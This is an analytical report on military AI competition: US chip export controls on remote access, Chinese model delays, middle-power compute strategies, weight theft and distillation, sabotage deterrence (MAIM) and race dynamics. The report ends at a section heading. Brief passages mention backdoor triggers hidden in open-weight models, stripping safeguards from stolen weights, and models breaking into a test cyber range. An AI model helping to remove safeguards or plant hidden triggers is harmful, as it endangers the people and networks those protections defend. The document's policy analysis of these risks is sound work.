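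The part on renting applies to data centres outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to one of these sites if it knows that the site provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes. The exporter cannot avoid this requirement by choosing not to check, because BIS presumes that it has this knowledge if the data centre will not say who its customers are.

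BIS measures computing power as "total processing performance". For each chip, this is the rated speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,830. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit of 12 million.

At 40 percent of their rated speed, those 758 chips would need more than five years for a training run of 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore enough for running models and training small ones, but not for training a frontier model. A company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected sites, but using them together for a large training run would exceed the limit. Such a run has to share work constantly, and data centres that share work over a network count as one site.

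The rule also covers chips already in place. A foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts using them to provide the restricted access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a third party also needs a licence if it uses such access to train models for the restricted companies. Some operators that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

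To make diversion harder, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still try to get around it by renting those, although it would then depend on an American provider. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. It now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, which a court may find hard to accept.

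Policy has loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as the H200 and began considering applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS will also consider applications under the November rule case by case, so how strict either policy is depends on which licences officials grant.

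### Do the controls slow Chinese laboratories?

Chip shortages first became obvious when Chinese companies tried to serve their users. After Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, users complained that it was slow, and the company publicly agreed. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that the shortage also helps explain why Chinese developers publish their models' weights, since companies abroad can then run the models on chips the developers cannot buy. If so, American chip controls have indirectly encouraged the open-weight releases that the PLA now uses.

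Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times based on unnamed sources. Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date.

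Only part of this is evidence about chips. One source blamed Zhipu's delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and the November rule was too new to have caused the delay. Moonshot's delay is a forecast, and a company that wants looser controls or more state support might exaggerate it. But Moonshot also reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, which is stronger evidence than a forecast.

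The White House alleges that Moonshot improperly used Nvidia chips and an Anthropic model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the model's gains, which it attributes to changes in the model's design.

Some Chinese developers are more exposed than others to US curbs on overseas computing. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while others combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

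### Do they speed up self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls create the competitor Washington fears. Developers that can buy Nvidia's chips have little reason to spend months rewriting their software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and without demanding customers, Huawei finds fewer of the faults in its chips. Once Nvidia's chips are unavailable, both the developers and Huawei have to improve. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term, but that the change could make China's AI industry less vulnerable later.

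American export controls have probably sped up a shift to Chinese chips that was coming anyway, so their long-term harm to the United States is probably smaller than critics suggest. The critics' argument is plausible, but it assumes that China would otherwise have been content to depend on Nvidia. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. The government evidently wanted self-reliance even when American chips were on sale.

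Demand also cannot make up for a shortage of chip factories. Triolo says that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training, and calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. If a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips appears that year, the case for the export controls will be much weaker.

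Chip export controls probably affect the PLA less directly than they affect Moonshot. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that between 2019 and 2025 the PLA sought advanced chips and computing equipment through a network of institutions and commercial firms. A tender does not prove that the chips were delivered, but the PLA needs only a few to run finished models, and small shipments are the hardest to stop. Delays in the models hurt the PLA more, because it gets them from commercial developers.

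### Options for states with little compute

Other states can rent computing power from American companies, build their own facilities, adapt open-weight models or specialise in work that needs fewer chips. Most do several of these.

Britain's Ministry of Defence rents computing power from Google under a £400 million contract for a secure cloud, signed in September 2025. Renting is quick, and Google's engineers know how to run the system, but the ministry depends on a foreign company that has to obey American law. Britain has tried to gain an advantage in data instead, through its agreement to train drone AI on Ukrainian battlefield footage.

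France is building more of its own military AI. In 2025 its armed forces opened Asgard, a supercomputer for secret AI work that is kept off the internet. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French developer, on French-controlled infrastructure. No American company can withdraw these models, although Asgard still runs on American chips. In return, France accepts models less capable than the best American ones.

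The United Arab Emirates uses its money, energy and land to obtain chips. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a planned 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and American companies are to use much of it. Emirati researchers also adapt open-weight models. Their K2 Think, released in September 2025, builds on Alibaba's Qwen, so the country combines American chips with a Chinese model. The US government can block chip exports by refusing licences, but it cannot do the same for a model that is already on Emirati computers.

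India subsidises access to a shared pool of AI chips, which had more than 38,000 chips by the end of 2025. Private companies own the chips, and the government's IndiaAI Mission pays part of the rent for start-ups, universities and public bodies. This gives many users access for the money spent, and the government does not have to run data centres. But the mission is civilian, and the armed forces would need separate secure sites for secret work.

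The November rule makes some of these choices harder. Malaysia and its neighbours had been attracting data centres partly because Chinese companies wanted to rent there. These countries now have to find other customers. The rule's exception for American companies also gives them an advantage over local owners.

### Could defence money help middle powers catch up?

In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) argues that the American and Chinese lead may not last. Governments are spending more on defence and giving AI a growing share. They also want domestic suppliers because they no longer trust foreign ones. This gives local companies customers, and what they learn from military work could spread to the rest of the economy, as happened in Silicon Valley.

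Bego adds that investors may become unwilling to keep paying for frontier models. Competition could then shift to cheap, open models and to finding good uses for them, where smaller countries are better placed. Bego calls these conclusions speculative. The paper also assumes fairly steady technical progress and leaves out the possibility of artificial general intelligence.

Reaching the frontier this way looks difficult. Countries other than the United States and China together host about 18 percent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, and American companies own part of that. The table compares some of the best-known projects with the 20 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

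| Project | Chips | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany | about 24,000 | 0.12% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine | 5,448 | 0.03% |
| US export approval for the Emirati company G42, November 2025 | up to 35,000 newer chips | about 0.4% |
| India's shared pool | over 38,000 of mixed types | about 0.2% if each matches an H100 |

A country that wants a larger share of the world's computing power also has to outpace global growth. If the world's stock keeps tripling each year, a country with 1 percent of it has to triple its own just to keep that share. To reach 10 percent in five years, it would have to multiply its computing power by about 4.8 every year.

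Defence money is unlikely to pay for that. Bego reports that private investment in defence, including in American firms, exceeded $48 billion in 2025. Large American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure that year. The comparison with Silicon Valley is also weak, because no middle power's defence ministry has a share of world research close to the Pentagon's in 1960.

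A collapse in AI investment could change the picture by making chips cheap, but GPU rental prices were rising in 2026, not falling.

Bego's argument is much stronger for military uses that need few chips. A drone's small onboard computer has to recognise a truck, and Ukraine became a leader in this through good data and constant testing, not large data centres. A middle power could plausibly lead in drones, sonar or translation for its own region while renting or downloading general-purpose models. That would make it a valuable ally, but it would still depend on others for anything that needs a frontier model.

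### How the states compare

| State | Who owns the compute | Military data | Can companies refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly a few private companies at home | Two decades of combat records | Yes, but the government may exclude them |
| China | Large companies and state hubs at home; some rented abroad | Much surveillance, little combat | No known public refusal |
| France | Some national machines, including a secret one | Its own forces' records | Probably, though no public dispute has tested it |
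| Britain | Mostly American cloud companies | Its own and some of Ukraine's | Yes, and the US government can restrict them |
| United Arab Emirates | State-linked and American companies, under US licences | Its own, including from Yemen | Unlikely for state-linked firms |
| India | Private companies, with public subsidies | Its own, including from the 2025 clash with Pakistan | Probably; little public evidence |

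American and Chinese companies differ, but less than it first appears. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that the Pentagon weakens each supplier's ability to enforce its own rules by hiring several at once. It cites a report that Google's classified agreement, which allows "any lawful government purpose", includes limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Google can still decline the next contract, and Anthropic sued and partly won.

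A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse the PLA or challenge it in court. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and Chinese courts are unlikely to rule against the PLA on such a matter. But the PLA may seldom need to compel anyone. In the study by McFaul and colleagues, 3,789 organisations bid for its AI contracts, more than twice as many as won one. A developer that publishes its model's weights also gives up the chance to refuse military use, whichever country it is in.

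Britain and other states that rent AI can be refused access by a foreign government as well as by a supplier. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, a ministry abroad that relied on them could have done nothing about it. An open-weight model would avoid that risk, but the best ones are Chinese, and a ministry would first have to make sure that nobody had hidden a trigger in the model.

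## Does concentrated compute and data give a lasting military lead?

Governments put up with depending on a handful of AI suppliers because they expect the best AI to make them stronger than their rivals and keep them that way. The argument for this has four premises:

1. More computing power and exclusive data produce better models.
2. Using AI to develop AI widens the leader's margin.
3. Better models produce better military results.
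4. Rivals cannot copy, steal or sabotage the leader's models.

If all four premises are true, the state with the most compute and data gets a lasting advantage. But if each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are a useful test of how much compute matters, because many of the best come from Chinese developers with far fewer chips than their American competitors. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

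This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Several flagship open models since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch, so the followers have stayed fairly close without catching up.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

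On some tests the gap nearly disappears. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, so on this test a restricted ability became available to everyone in about four months.

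The United States hosts about seven times as much AI compute as China. If the world's stock of compute triples every year, that difference equals about 21 months of growth, yet the best Chinese models are only three to seven months behind. The comparison is rough, because the national totals include chips used for other work and Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. Still, extra compute seems to give a much smaller lead in model quality than its quantity suggests.

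The published estimates may also understate the gap. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Raschka compares released models, but the leading companies have stronger ones in-house.

Many users cannot run the best open models either. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, one recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server trails the leading closed model by 10 points on the same index, and the best that fits on one chip trails it by 23.

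Compute remains valuable after training. If two states had equally good models but one had seven times as many chips, it could run about seven times as many agents, and so search more enemy software for flaws or read more intercepted messages. Tests of a single model don't measure this advantage, which may be more dependable than the one compute gives in training.

The case for exclusive data is narrower, and is strongest for sensor recordings that have no substitute on the web.

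### Why a short lag can matter more than it used to

A follower's gap in capability is its lag in months multiplied by the speed of progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives figures for this speed. The company measured how badly its models predict the next piece of text in a fixed set of its own code, using log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91.

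In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the score fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since. A developer six months behind OpenAI would have been 0.011 worse at the old pace, but would be 0.078 worse at the new one, which is nearly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point about Chinese models in *On Kimi K3*: they are fewer months behind than before, but each month now represents more progress.

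A small difference in score can also determine whether a model has an ability at all. OpenAI reports that powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged once its models' scores fell below 0.8, and that nobody could have known this in advance. A follower's model scoring 0.82 might lack an ability the leader's model already has, even though it predicts almost as well on average.

A British test shows how abrupt such a change can be. The AI Security Institute built a well-defended imitation of a company network and told models to take control of its research section. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

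The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than the institute intended, so the test does not prove that they could break into a real military network. But an army that had tested its defences only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far too confident in them.

A temporary lead can also have lasting effects, which is probably the best reason to care about one. In six months, a state could plant hidden access in a rival's networks, or find and fix the flaws in its own. The rival might then build an equally capable model without undoing these effects.

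### Does automated development widen the gap?

The best evidence that automation speeds up the leading AI companies is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. OpenAI's falling log-perplexity is weaker evidence because, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation.

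gw, a pseudonymous user of the LessWrong forum, goes further in *gw's Shortform* (2026) and claims that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved its technical problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power that had built up. If so, much of the acceleration was catching up, and the pace should slow again. OpenAI expects the opposite and thinks AI could bring a flood of advances in this kind of training as soon as 2027.

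Even a lasting acceleration would widen the gap only if the followers sped up less. Suppose the leader and the follower both gain 14 points a year on some index, about the pace Epoch AI measures for the frontier on its own index. AI then doubles the leader's pace to 28 points. If the follower, with slightly weaker AI, speeds up to 25 points, the gap grows by only 3 points a year. If a shortage of chips for experiments holds the follower to 17, the gap grows by 11.

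Chips could become more important as AI takes over research, because a leader with more chips could run more AI researchers and more of their experiments. In the growth model for AI research, the size of this effect depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for experiments, which nobody knows.

The gap in months between the leaders and those behind them has not clearly widened so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while the British figures for cybersecurity show the gap shrinking. But if the leaders keep their best models for internal research, the published gap could stay at three or four months while the actual gap grows.

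### Turning a better model into a better army

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination. Bauschard objects that many discussions of the AI race treat models as decisive and neglect factories, energy, logistics and alliances. A military that can use a model to plan a missile strike in seconds still needs enough missiles to carry it out.

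In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, offered a theory of when inventions change the balance of power. He argued that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it. Britain led in aircraft carriers at the end of the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies did more to learn how to fight with them. When an innovation is cheap but needs a lot of reorganisation, a rich and established military can lose its advantage to a newcomer.

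Military AI fits that description fairly well. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but a force that buys access to one pays only a small part of that cost. To benefit from it, the force may have to change who sees data, who approves software and how many staff officers a headquarters has.

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy. Germany had outstanding science in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained many more ordinary engineers who could use new machines and pulled ahead economically. Drawing on Ding, Bego distinguishes the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI and to find uses for it. Bego thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two races.

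Ding's cases played out over decades, so they are an uncertain guide to how quickly AI will spread. AI may spread faster than electricity did because AI agents can install software, convert data and train their users, though an agent still needs permission to enter a classified network.

Officials' accounts from September 2026 support the adoption theories. The official who got more done with Claude at home also told Vincent that other programs could not use GenAI.mil's models and that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox. Another official had banned staff from bringing in work they had not run through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. Both officials had access to some of the world's best models, so how useful the models were to them depended on software connections and habits.

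Money is another obstacle. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion in June 2026, mostly for defence, but set aside none of it specifically for AI software. Commands usually buy such software from accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained those accounts. Commands may still buy AI software without a dedicated fund, but it must compete with flight hours for money. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and would benefit from such a fund.

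Policy can also limit a military's use of AI. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software used in weapons and control systems by 1 September, but about a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately. Meanwhile, the NSA was testing Anthropic's Mythos on American military networks and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a Hindustan Times summary of New York Times reporting.

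There is also evidence that AI improves results. Emelia Probasco reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, needed about 20 people to match the targeting efficiency that took some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq campaign. The corps achieved this through years of exercises in which soldiers and engineers improved the software together. It did so before today's frontier models existed, so the result supports investing in adoption at least as much as in better models.

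In cybersecurity, better models seem to help sooner. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarizes a paper on 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview. These firms disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than expected when compared with 267 Chinese firms that could not use the model, and about 40 percent more when compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which may have been unusually capable, but even the smaller gain is substantial for a few months of early access.

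### Errors in the field

Targeting depends much more on local conditions. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force target-recognition system that had seemed about 90 percent accurate. With data from a different sensor and angle, its accuracy fell to about 25 percent, yet it still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021).

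Maven had a similar weakness. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time and less than 30 percent in snow. Current models are better, but changes in weather, sensors and enemy behaviour still affect their accuracy, and an enemy can cause such changes on purpose.

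Errors do more harm when people check the results too quickly. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a system that marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that a sample check had found the system correct about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

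A better model might have made fewer mistakes, but people decided to accept a 10 percent error rate and such short checks. A military that uses a better model to approve more targets with the same care could make more errors in total.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives another reason to doubt that better test scores will carry over to the field. It uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that real work is messier than benchmarks, and that models complete much shorter tasks in practice than popular forecasts imply. Military work is usually messier still, and the enemy is trying to make it fail. Better models are therefore most likely to produce a quick advantage in cyber operations, where the model can do much of the work itself and soon gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

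### Copying and stealing the lead

A rival can get a leader's model by stealing its weights, which are an ordinary file, about 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3. A spy could copy a file of that size over a network in about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second, or in more than four months if the owner limited all outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second. Such limits do little to stop an insider who copies the file to a disk.

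*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights. It concluded that protecting the weights against the most determined operations of the most capable states was not yet possible and would need years of work and government help.

Stealing the leader's current model doesn't give the thief the skills or computing power to build the next one, so the thief would have to steal again a few months later or fall behind. The theft could still be disastrous for the victim, since the thief could remove the model's safeguards and immediately use its abilities.

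Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is easier than theft and sometimes happens through ordinary customer accounts. The US government has accused Chinese companies of doing it on an "industrial scale", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The US has held back from sanctions partly because China could restrict supplies of rare earths, which American missiles and drones need. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly helped Moonshot's Kimi K3 but is far from the whole explanation for its gains, many of which came from the model's great size.

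Distillation requires access to the leading model's answers, so rivals cannot use it to copy a model that a company or an army keeps to itself. Secrecy therefore helps protect the lead, but the developer gives up revenue and the chance to discover faults through wide use.

A rival may not need to match the leader. Mediafax reports that in one set of simulated break-ins, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 percent of its goals and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker using DeepSeek could try at least five times as often for the same money. In the harder scenario, moving from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's reached 21.

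Epoch AI's October research likewise found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A defender with a better model is still exposed if it installs updates slowly. The claim that rivals cannot copy or steal the lead therefore looks like the weakest of the four premises. A leader can probably stay ahead by developing new abilities, but it can't expect to keep any of them to itself for long.

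### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that cannot catch up might try to stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

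Their argument starts with a state that is about to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. The state might dominate every other state if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone might suffer if it doesn't. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because the state can foresee this, it has little to gain from racing for dominance and holds back, as do its rivals.

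Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of escalation. A rival first spies on a state's AI project, then sabotages it covertly, for instance by having an insider damage a training run. If that fails, the rival can launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally attack the sites physically. They argue that large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, so something like mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists. To make it stable, they recommend that states make the ladder clear to one another and build data centres away from cities.

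Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a breakthrough or could attack because of a false alarm. AI research becomes automated gradually, without a distinct event like a nuclear missile launch. By August 2026, Claude already did more than a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work under light supervision, and no state treated this as a reason to attack.

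Sabotage may also achieve too little. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question whether attacks could reliably stop a programme that can spread its work over many sites, and warn that attacks could start a wider war. A developer with backups can resume training on other chips. Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a discouraging precedent, since Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme.

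In a reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear red lines or certain success. A state may hold back if it sees a fair chance of losing a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They suggest that rivals focus on preventing AI from taking over AI research at great speed, a change that spies could notice inside a company.

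That reply is partly right, but a threat has to be believable and worse than the alternative. Cyber sabotage is believable, but it may only cause a delay. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would do more damage, but it would risk war between nuclear powers over a capability that might never arrive. MAIM is therefore a better reason for a leader to expect sabotage than to expect stability, though either outcome counts against a lasting lead.

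### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every intellectual field. Its *2024 Report to Congress* recommended multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and DX ratings, the highest legal priority, for the supplies they need.

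The case for the programme depends mostly on whether a lead would last. If the first to build AGI stays ahead, a government cannot leave the timing to companies that must also please customers and shareholders. It could pool chips that competitors now use separately, protect model weights better than a company can and direct some of the work towards defence. The original Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, which many physicists had thought impossible during the war.

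Money is now a less convincing reason for such a programme. That project cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output in its peak year, according to a 2009 comparison by the Congressional Research Service. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion a year. Large American technology companies spent more than twice that on infrastructure in 2025 without a programme of this kind. DX-rated orders could also leave the leading developers with fewer chips, unless they held the contracts.

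The physicists at Los Alamos knew what a successful bomb test would look like, whereas researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. The commission's recommendation also assumes that China is racing to build AGI, but its report gave little direct evidence of this.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that a state project would alarm China and invite sabotage. Its sites would be visible, and secrecy would make rivals assume the worst. Secrecy also failed to preserve the American nuclear lead in the 1940s. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on designs from Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States.

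The proposal has had some influence on government language. Trump's 2025 order on the Genesis Mission compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission supports scientific research and does not put the leading AI companies under government direction.

### Two states choosing between speed and caution

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. Even if Washington wants only to defend itself, China may see an American AI project as preparation for an attack and speed up its own work. Washington then takes this as proof that it was right to hurry.

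A simple game shows the incentives for two states that can each develop AI fast or cautiously. Each cell lists State A's result, then State B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | State B is cautious | State B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| State A is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A is fast | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being cautious. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 0 by being cautious. Going fast is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", quoted in Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, fits it well.

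The table leaves out accidents. Suppose each state that goes fast creates a risk, such as losing control of its AI, that lowers both states' payoffs by 1.5 on average. Going fast against a cautious rival then yields 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is worse than the 3 from joint caution. Against a fast rival, going fast yields 2 − 3 = −1, which is still slightly better than the 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 from caution. Each state is now better off doing whatever it expects the other to do, and joint caution can last if they trust each other. If each risk lowers payoffs by more than 2, caution is better whatever the rival does.

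In this example, the outcome depends entirely on how dangerous leaders think speed is and how much they think a lead is worth. A government will race unnecessarily if it overrates the military value of a few months' lead or underrates the risk of accidents.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can move faster by skipping safety work. In the model, the danger can grow when teams know one another's progress, because a team that learns it is just behind has a reason to take more risk, although one that learns it is far ahead has room to be careful.

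In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for slower AI improvement so that safety work can keep up. He wants to use the American lead to make time for this work, and urges democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over China, partly by restricting China's access to chips. A leader six months ahead can spend up to six months on extra safety work before its rival catches up, provided the rival does not speed up.

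Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland concludes that the United States should pause and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a lead of a few months would help safety much less than Amodei suggests, though it could still leave time for the most urgent tests.

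Amodei's plan also illustrates the security dilemma. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Keeping a lead may seem to an American reader like the responsible way to make caution possible, but a Chinese official has to consider what else the United States might do with that lead.

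## Concentrated power at home and the checks on it

American citizens have as much reason as Chinese officials to ask what Washington might do with a lead in AI. President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, raised a similar concern about the arms industry in his farewell address in January 1961, when he warned against "unwarranted influence" by what he called the military-industrial complex. He said the country had no arms industry until the Second World War, but by 1961 it was spending more on military security each year than all American corporations earned in net income, according to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*.

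Eisenhower also gave a less quoted warning about science. He feared that federal money would come to dominate the country's scholars and that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Businesses have since replaced the federal government as the main source of American research money, so academics now depend on companies as well as on the state. The danger to policy has probably grown, because officials need a few companies to tell them what the best AI models can do.

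Eisenhower thought the country needed an arms industry, and he relied on alert citizens to keep it in check.

### What the complex is and what harm it could do

The military-industrial-academic complex is the network of armed forces, suppliers and universities that depend on one another for money, ideas and staff. The historian Stuart Leslie used the term in the title of his 1993 book about MIT and Stanford during the Cold War. Such a network can form without anyone planning it, because everyone involved in the decision gains if a programme goes ahead. The general gets a better weapon, the company gets a contract, the professor gets a grant and the legislator gets jobs for constituents.

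Critics blame the complex for several harms that can occur separately.

| Harm | What happens | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wasteful or biased policy | The government buys weapons that don't work or that it doesn't need | Failed tests, unused equipment |
| Capture of the state by suppliers | Companies shape the rules and plans that are supposed to control them | Officials who repeatedly put the industry's interests before the public's |
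| Seizure of power by a few | A leader or a small group uses military AI to rule without consent | Powerful systems that obey one person, with nobody else able to inspect them |

A remedy for one of these harms can make another worse. A government that owned every AI chip in the country would have little to fear from its suppliers, but its leader would find it easier to seize power.

### The critics' case

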